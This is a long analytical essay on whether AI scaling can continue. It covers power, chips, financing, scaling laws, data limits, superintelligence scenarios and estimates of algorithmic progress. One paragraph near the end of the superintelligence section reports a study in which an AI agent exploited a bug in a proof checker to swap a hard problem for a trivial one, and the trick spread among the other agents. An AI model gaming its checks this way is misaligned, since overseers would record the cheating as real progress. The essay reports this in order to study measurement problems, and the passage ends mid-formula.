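In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected electrical power to be the first limit on growth. The power drawn by a frontier training run has been growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, according to Epoch AI, and the largest runs of 2025 used more than 100 megawatts. If that trend continued, the largest runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power stations generate. All the AI chips in the world together drew roughly that much when their total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, excluding cooling and other overheads (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives "over 10 GW").

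So far builders have kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. The largest sites now have a capacity of close to a gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, so that no single place has to supply all the electricity. They can also build their own gas plants, or solar farms with batteries, instead of waiting for the grid. With these options, power seems more likely to add costs and delays up to 2030 than to impose a fixed limit.

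### Chips and memory

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

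Prices suggest that factories are holding back growth, rather than buyers losing interest, which sales figures alone can't show. According to Epoch AI, the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is hard to explain if demand was weakening. Epoch AI also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10 times a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4 times. Memory speed on the chips was growing 4.1 times a year, faster than arithmetic speed, but it remained the tighter constraint for long requests.

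Rising demand from customers might take chips away from training. Epoch AI argues that it won't take many, because a better-trained model needs less computation for each answer. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on running its models. If ten times more training let it run them with a tenth of the compute, it could get the same results from 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A company short of chips would then have reason to train more. The argument depends on the two kinds of compute continuing to substitute for each other at about that rate.

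### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have increased their capital spending more slowly, by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

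In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

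Sustaining this growth for a decade would be much harder. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips, increasing computing power 4 times a year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy now produces in a year. That could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth first, so a forecast that relies on this pace into the 2030s assumes that AI will transform the economy before superintelligence arrives.

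Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing. Companies that spent the same amount on chips each year would keep adding to their stock for several years, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

### How long a run can take

Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may finish with a better model at the same time.

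The best length for a training run depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. Suppose they together improve at a continuous rate g, and a run must end at time T. If it starts at time s, its effective compute is proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s). Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second, and their product is largest when T − s = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithmic progress to be 3× a year and hardware progress 1.35×, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress makes long runs less worthwhile. At 6× a year, the best length would be under six months.

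If the trend since 2020 continues, training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless companies add chips faster. The trend may have ended already, as Epoch AI mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If so, developers could still make a one-time, roughly fourfold increase in compute by lengthening runs to the limit.

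### How far scaling can go by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis concluded that training runs of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, a jump similar in size to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The most likely limit was power, followed by chip manufacturing. The 2025 study extrapolated the trend instead of estimating the maximum, and arrived at 10^29 FLOP. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Public human-written text might run out before then, but Epoch AI expected other kinds of data, including model-generated text, to fill the gap. It found no clearly decisive technical obstacle and thought the largest uncertainty was whether investors would keep paying.

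A training run of 10^29 FLOP would use 200 times as much computation as Grok 4's. If the largest runs grow 5 times a year from July 2025, they will reach that size in late 2028. At 3.6 times a year, they will reach it in autumn 2029, and at 2.5 times, in spring 2031. The forecast for 2030 would therefore still hold after a moderate slowdown, but not if growth soon fell to the rate at which chip sales are growing.

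In November 2026 Epoch AI still said the trends appeared set to continue through 2030. In its May newsletter it was more doubtful, and expected the leading companies either to slow down or to dominate the industry within a few years. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If compute now grows 5 times a year, it would then grow 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years at that rate.

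Beyond 2030, delays in communication between chips become another obstacle, which more money and electricity wouldn't remove. A training run is a long series of steps, and in each one the chips have to exchange results before the next can begin. Adding chips lets a developer do more work within a step but does little to shorten these delays. Epoch AI estimated that the delays would limit runs on current hardware to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If the computing power used in training grew 5 times a year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach that limit between the end of 2030 and early 2033. Going further would take faster connections, a different network layout or methods that process much more data in each step.

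### Ten years of hardware alone

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into very large ones over ten years. The table shows how much hardware compute would grow, excluding gains from better algorithms, and how much annual spending would have to change to pay for it. One spending column assumes that computation per dollar keeps growing by the recent factor of 1.49 a year. The other uses Epoch AI's longer-run average of 1.3.

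| Growth per year | Compute after ten years | Spending needed if chips improve 1.49× a year | Spending needed if chips improve 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | about 10 million× | 180,000× | 710,000× |
| 2.5× | about 9,500× | 180× | 690× |
| 1.3× | about 14× | 0.26× | 1× |

At the recent rate of improvement, chip performance per dollar would grow 54-fold over the decade. That may be achievable, since Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which hardware can improve at least another 50-fold. But if the true limit is near 50-fold, a decade of growth at this rate would use up roughly all the remaining room for improvement.

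Today's economy could not support growth in training compute of 5 times a year until 2036. The cost of a training run would rise from $500 million today to about $90 trillion, most of current gross world product. If power demand kept growing 2.1 times a year after reaching 10 gigawatts in 2030, one run would draw about 860 gigawatts in 2036, a third of the electricity the world now uses. Developers would also have to overcome the limit that delays between chips place on training.

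If the computing power used in a training run grew 2.5 times a year for a decade, the cost of a run would rise from $500 million to about $90 billion, which the largest companies might be able to pay. Supplying the chips would be harder. Even if the run's share of the world's stock of AI computing power rose from 2.5% to 25%, the stock would have to grow 950 times, or nearly double every year. At the recent rate of chip improvement, annual spending on AI would have to rise about 18 times, to something like $18 trillion. For the computing power sold each year to keep growing 2.5 times a year, spending would have to reach $180 trillion.

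Computing power would still grow 1.3-fold a year if spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their longer-run rate. Ten years at that pace would increase it by the same factor as about 20 months of 5-fold annual growth.

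## How more computation turns into more capable AI

A forecast of how large training runs will become is useful only if we can tell what the resulting models will be able to do. The best-measured link is between compute and prediction error. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Its prediction error, called loss, is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to model size, the amount of text and training compute.

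### The scaling law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the reducible part of the loss. A/N^a comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b comes from the limited amount of training text.

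Training takes about 6ND FLOP, because each token requires about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best choice by substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. The best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Since a and b are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text.

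The constants in the original paper fit the data poorly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published results were rounded too coarsely. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. These imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The table applies the corrected values to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, and to a model with 100 times the compute.

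| | Chinchilla | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A/N^a | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| B/D^b | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Multiplying training compute by 100 roughly halves the reducible loss, to 44% of its earlier value, or 49% with the original constants. If compute grows fivefold each year, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years, and after ten years 6% of the reducible loss would be left. Over the same ten years, growth of 2.5 times a year would leave 20%, and 1.3 times a year would leave 63%.

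But the total loss falls by only about 4%. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and by this formula no model could exceed 16.2%.

### Why a smooth fall in error does not predict abilities

It is hard to say what a rise from 13.9% to 15.2% would let a model do, and no value of L in the formula corresponds to human-level AI. The loss, L, is an average over every token in the text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with whether the model can find the flaw in a proof or plan a research project. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and notes that Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also checked their conclusions on such tasks.

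Abilities can also appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of superintelligence written mostly at Google DeepMind, notes that at least some apparent jumps in ability may come from the way researchers score the tests. An all-or-nothing score hides the steady improvement in the individual steps, but the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole task finished.

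The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in 256 eight-hour tasks. To complete half of the eight-hour tasks, it would need a failure rate one eighth as high. Forecasting abilities from the scaling law would require knowing how much each fall in loss reduces the failure rate, which the law does not specify.

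### The case for compute as the main driver

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) is the best-known statement of the view that AI advances mainly through methods that can use more computation. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but simpler methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Sutton singled out two such methods, search and learning.

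Genewein and colleagues suggest why this might hold generally. Learning is a search through possible models of the world and planning is a search through possible futures, so more compute allows more searching, which gives better results. But they caution that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the large gains have come from methods that make the search more efficient.

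The history of language models is more direct evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 with 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 with 2 × 10^25, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Under the corrected scaling law, each increase would remove a little over half of the reducible loss. Each model was plainly more capable than its predecessor. Before 2020, most AI researchers looked to new network designs for progress, and the idea that scale could supply most of what intelligence requires was unfashionable.

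A better division of compute between model size and training text can make a model more capable without using more compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters and trained on four times as much text. It did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute is equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, depending on the scale.

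### The price of each further gain

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor returns. In a chart that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that halving the loss again would take a further million times as much compute, and that the halving after that was probably out of reach.

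Ord's factor of a million and the factor of 100 in the worked example measure different things. Ord's is the increase in compute needed to halve the *total* loss, using a formula from 2020 that has no floor. In the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 and the floor is 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve that loss. Ord observes that the newer results look even worse than the older ones, because the loss stops falling in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A floor would produce that bend, and if the floor comes from the unpredictability of text, the bend doesn't show that models have stopped learning.

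Returns still diminish on either measure, so progress depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If growth in training compute slowed from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of 1.3, the reducible loss would shrink at about a sixth of its present rate. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. Ord thinks they have reduced the compute needed for a given score without making returns diminish any less steeply.

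He also concedes that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its accuracy. In the 100-step task, for example, a model that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 can do work that a model with ten times the error rate usually fails to finish. In Ord's account, the scaling laws impressed Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two early champions of scaling, because spending could still increase so much. A big company could afford even thousands of times the cost of the largest experiment, and the prize was the ability to automate a large part of human work.

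### What "more compute" means since reasoning models

The scaling law describes only pretraining. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning at length as it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful reasoning more likely. During inference, the finished model can reason for longer, or make several attempts, before it answers.

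OpenAI's chart for o1 plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord pointed out that the line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much compute. One likely reason is that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it only one right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens.

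At first, developers could greatly expand reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because it made up so little of the total. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9% if it starts at 1% of a model's training compute, but raises it 5.5-fold if it starts at half. That early period seems to be ending. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often built on reinforcement learning, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of compute.

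Training compute alone can be a misleading guide to how capable a model is. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the stronger GPT-5 in August. It did not publish the training compute for either, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less.

This is strong evidence against treating training compute as a measure of ability over periods of a few months, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general. GPT-5 used extra inference compute to reason at length before answering hard questions. The training figures also leave out the compute used in experiments through which OpenAI learned how to train such a model. And GPT-5 might have been better with more compute, as defenders of scaling would expect. Epoch AI itself expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

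Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements increasingly came from work done after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still helped. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from simple errors in long tasks.

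Long reasoning can be very expensive. Ord cites a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model, which cost a lot to run on puzzles that a person would solve for less than $5 and that his ten-year-old child could do. But the price of the first success is a poor guide to the price a few years later. Genewein and colleagues cite research finding that the price of reaching a fixed test score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year since 2023, partly because of competition among sellers. At that pace, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 to $8 in three years.

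### Running out of text

The amount of text a model needs grows roughly with the square root of compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, would need a model with about 29 trillion parameters and 580 trillion tokens of text. The carefully filtered public collections that Genewein and colleagues mention contain about 3 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that developers often train on far more text to get a small model that is cheap to run.

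Training on the same text again helps less each time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the scaling law that replaces the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) with smaller effective values when unique text is scarce. Developers can also train models on text that models have written, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

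AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows a way round the shortage of text. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network then learned from the results. The extra compute produced data that was better than the network's own first guesses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming uses a similar loop. Genewein and colleagues think that with methods like this, the shortage could delay progress without stopping it. But the loop needs a reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. Games have winners and programs can be tested, but a business strategy or a theory of history can't be checked as quickly.

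### The missing idea

Some critics think present methods won't produce human-level AI, however much data or compute they use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack the kind of model of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right, larger training runs will still improve language models, but human-level AI will require different methods.

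Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees that something is missing but expects the gap to be small. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes him as saying in January 2026 that human-level AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning from experience, better memory, more efficient handling of long texts, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He still expected human-level AI in about 2030, give or take a year. Someone can therefore believe that an idea is missing and still expect human-level AI soon. The date depends largely on whether the missing idea can be added to existing systems or would replace them.

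Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI. They expect some of what is missing, such as continual learning, to come from extending those methods, because many researchers are already working on it with the largest models. A completely new kind of network or training procedure would be much harder to predict.

They also describe an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. This is an intuition, not an experimental result. A person with no access to later physics would almost certainly fail too, since getting from that science to general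 relativity took a whole society centuries of observation and argument.

Results from 2026 make a strong version of the missing-idea objection harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and its release of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with versions that a computer can check. They also cite the translation of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Present methods can evidently do more than repeat their training text. But results are easiest to check in mathematics and software, so these successes are much weaker evidence that a system could learn a new job over several months or decide which scientific question is worth asking.

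### From human level to superhuman

If some mixture of compute and new ideas produces human-level AI, more compute could extend its abilities by running it faster, running more copies or letting it reason for longer. Whether the result would be superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow millions of copies working together to count as one system. Bostrom's definition doesn't count the scientific community as a superintelligence, so a huge organisation of human-level AIs might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard without clearly meeting his.

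The number of copies needed is plausible. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. Matching that in one year would take 200,000 copies of a human-level AI running at human speed, or 20,000 running ten times as fast. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, the Prometheus data centre had the raw speed for 1.5 million copies at human speed, although a real human-level system might need far more computation than a brain.

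Faster thinking helps more than additional copies of an AI when work has to happen in order. Imagine a ten-year project with eight years of work that a team can divide, one year of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and one year of waiting for experiments. With unlimited copies at human speed, the project would still take two years. If the copies also thought ten times as fast, it would take 1.1 years. The speedup would fall just short of tenfold because the year of waiting would remain. More compute does not make cells grow faster or shorten the construction of a chip factory.

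Copies may also add less than the same number of people would, because they start with the same knowledge and presumably the same blind spots, while human organisations benefit from members who know different things. But copies can exchange information very quickly, and a developer can start or stop thousands of them as needed. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question which kinds of problem a large group of copies can solve better than one. Still, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

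They are less hopeful about longer reasoning. They think it could not take a human-level system to superintelligence on its own, because today's models gain from extra inference compute for a while and then level off fairly quickly. OpenAI's chart for o1 is consistent with this pattern. The score climbs from 20% to 80%, which is the steep middle of a curve that has to flatten as it approaches 100%, so harder tests would be needed to find out whether the ability itself had levelled off.

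In theory, compute alone is enough to make AI more capable. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Known algorithms come closer to it with more compute, but the amount they need grows so fast that they are useless in practice. Working AI systems avoid this problem by making assumptions that narrow the search, but those assumptions can also limit what the systems can learn. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a single system would in practice need new ideas as well as compute, while a group of human-level systems might become superhuman through size alone.

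### How far compute could go in the time available

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), then round down. Ten years of this growth would increase effective compute 10 billion times. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, it would then be possible to run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

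That is an upper scenario, because today's economy could not support such growth in investment for ten years. They also consider what would happen if investment stopped growing. Hardware and algorithms together would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, or about a million over a decade. A workload that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $1,000. This calculation applies to work that AI can already do, so it can't be used to predict when the first human-level system will arrive.

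For a deadline at the end of 2036, the time left after that first system appears matters more than the ten-year total. Suppose it appeared at the end of 2033. If the compute needed to run it then fell fourfold each year, the compute that first ran one copy could run 64 by the deadline. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, there would be enough for 1,000 copies. Either increase could be enough if the original system needed little compute and thousands of copies were already running. If the original needed a large data centre to itself, 64 copies would amount to a small research group.

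The original version of the DeepMind paper, as quoted in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, concludes from this reasoning only that superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". Of the four routes the paper considers, scaling is the only one with enough past data to extrapolate. The others are new AI paradigms, groups of AIs and AI that improves itself. The obstacles it lists include shortages of data, money and energy, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder as a field matures, and deliberate slowdowns by governments. Genewein and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these is to stop progress.

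Developers improve AI by measuring whether each change helps, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. Above human level, developers can no longer compare a system's answers with an expert's. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A developer who relied on the checker's score would have recorded the cheating as progress in mathematics, and more compute would have given the agents more chances to find the bug.

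## How algorithmic progress is measured

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, including a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Epoch AI used the same factor to work out the best length for a training run. The evidence for any such number comes from studies of past progress, whose results vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the studies' error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

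The rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal for a ten-year forecast. Suppose human-level AI needed 1,000 times more training compute than the largest run so far, and hardware did not improve. Better algorithms would close that gap in three years if they improved 10× a year, in about six years at 3×, and in 38 years at 1.2×.

### Retraining old and new methods

The most direct way to measure an improvement is to train models with and without it on the same data, then compare the compute they need to reach the same score. In this example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a language model by the old method with three amounts of compute and by the new method with the smallest of the three.

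| Training compute | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.60 | 3.42 |
| 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.50 | |
| 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 3.40 | |

Each doubling of compute lowers the old method's loss by 0.10. To lower its loss from 3.60 to 3.42, the old method would need 0.18 ÷ 0.10 = 1.8 doublings, or 2^1.8 ≈ 3.5 times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 3.5, and a run of 10^18 FLOP with the new method counts as 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP of effective compute. If the two methods are three years apart, the gain averages 3.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.5× a year.

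Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported a combined gain of about 3.5× from an experiment with three algorithmic changes. His team at the University of Chicago took a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and added LayerNorm, which stabilises the numbers passing between a network's layers; RoPE, which encodes each word's position; and FlashAttention, which reduces the traffic between a chip and its memory. LayerNorm dates from 2016 and FlashAttention from 2022, so the gain is only about 1.23× a year, but researchers made many other improvements in those six years.

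An experiment like this has the great advantage of isolating the algorithm's effect. But researchers have to choose which improvements to test, and those outside the big companies can usually afford only small models. Josephson's team also kept the training data fixed, measured loss instead of useful abilities, and left out everything developers do after pretraining. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Six 1.2× improvements would multiply to about 3×, so an experiment that tests only famous inventions could miss a good deal of progress.

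### Fitting a line or a formula to published systems

Researchers can also measure algorithmic progress using data on existing models. For each model, they collect the release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. They then pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

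A trend line fitted to only a few models can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Other researchers fit a formula that relates a model's capability to its compute and date, which lets them use models of every capability level at once. They have to divide each year's improvement between larger training runs and better algorithms, which is hard because both have grown together. They usually assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given date, and that a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale.

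*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested the assumption about scale on scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It compared the effect of compute in later periods with its effect between October 2022 and September 2023. The effect was larger in every later period, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The baseline estimate was imprecise (0.64, with a standard error of 0.25), so the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

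### Estimates from before the language-model boom

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reviewed existing records from fields including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, logic problems and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, though the data were often noisy. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months and gains are counted in doublings, better algorithms alone would improve performance by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 a year.

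In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year over seven years (44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7). Cotra relied on this work in her forecast of when training compute would suffice for transformative AI.

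Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a faster rate in 2022 by fitting a statistical model to many image-recognition systems. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, with an 80% interval of about 1.8× to 6×. The older figure lies just below that interval, although it also concerns image recognition. It is based on a single target that was already beaten in 2012, which may not be typical of the field.

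### Estimates for language models

The figure of 3× comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used more than 200 evaluations of how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The study extended the scaling law so that a model's effective size and effective data could grow with its release date. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a 2.8× reduction per year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×.

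The study's often-quoted total, a 22,000-fold saving over 11 years, works out at only 2.5× a year. At the rounded figure of 3× a year, the total would have been 177,000-fold. The difference between the two rates is trivial compared with the study's uncertainty, but compounding 3× instead of 2.5× over a decade gives about six times as much progress.

The study also estimated that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, was equivalent to almost two years of progress at the average rate. At one halving every eight months, that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of up to eight. This estimate is rougher than the overall rate because, according to the study, its model could not reliably measure individual innovations.

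#### Whitfill's objection

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill questioned whether the statistics could separate algorithms from compute at all. He pointed out that the data don't capture all of a developer's algorithmic quality, and that developers with better algorithms may choose different amounts of compute.

Suppose that ten times more compute raises a capability score by one point. In one year, the developer with ten times more compute than its rival also has better algorithms, which add another point. An analyst who can't see the algorithms will credit the whole two-point lead to compute. The next year, the best score rises by three points while compute grows tenfold. The analyst attributes two of those points to compute and one to algorithms, when compute contributed one and algorithms two. The analyst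 therefore estimates that the algorithmic gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3, when the true figure is 100.

The bias reverses if developers with better algorithms use less compute than their rivals. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. In a simple simulation, Whitfill found that the bias could reach a factor of four in either direction.

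Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's review of the evidence, accepts that the objection may be devastating. He says growth might be as much as nine times slower than his study estimated. If that refers to the exponential growth rate, a yearly factor of 3 falls to 3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13, and the gain over ten years falls from 59,000-fold to 3.4-fold. This is an extreme case, and the objection alone doesn't show whether the study's estimate is too high or too low. To determine that, researchers would need data on how good each developer's algorithms are, which companies keep secret.

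Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how the length of task that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, depends on training compute and algorithms. Epoch AI lists their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

#### Combining many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks are poor measures of long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its formula gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of about 50% when the two are equal. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability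 of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

To extract a rate of algorithmic progress, they wrote capability as

C = k log F + b

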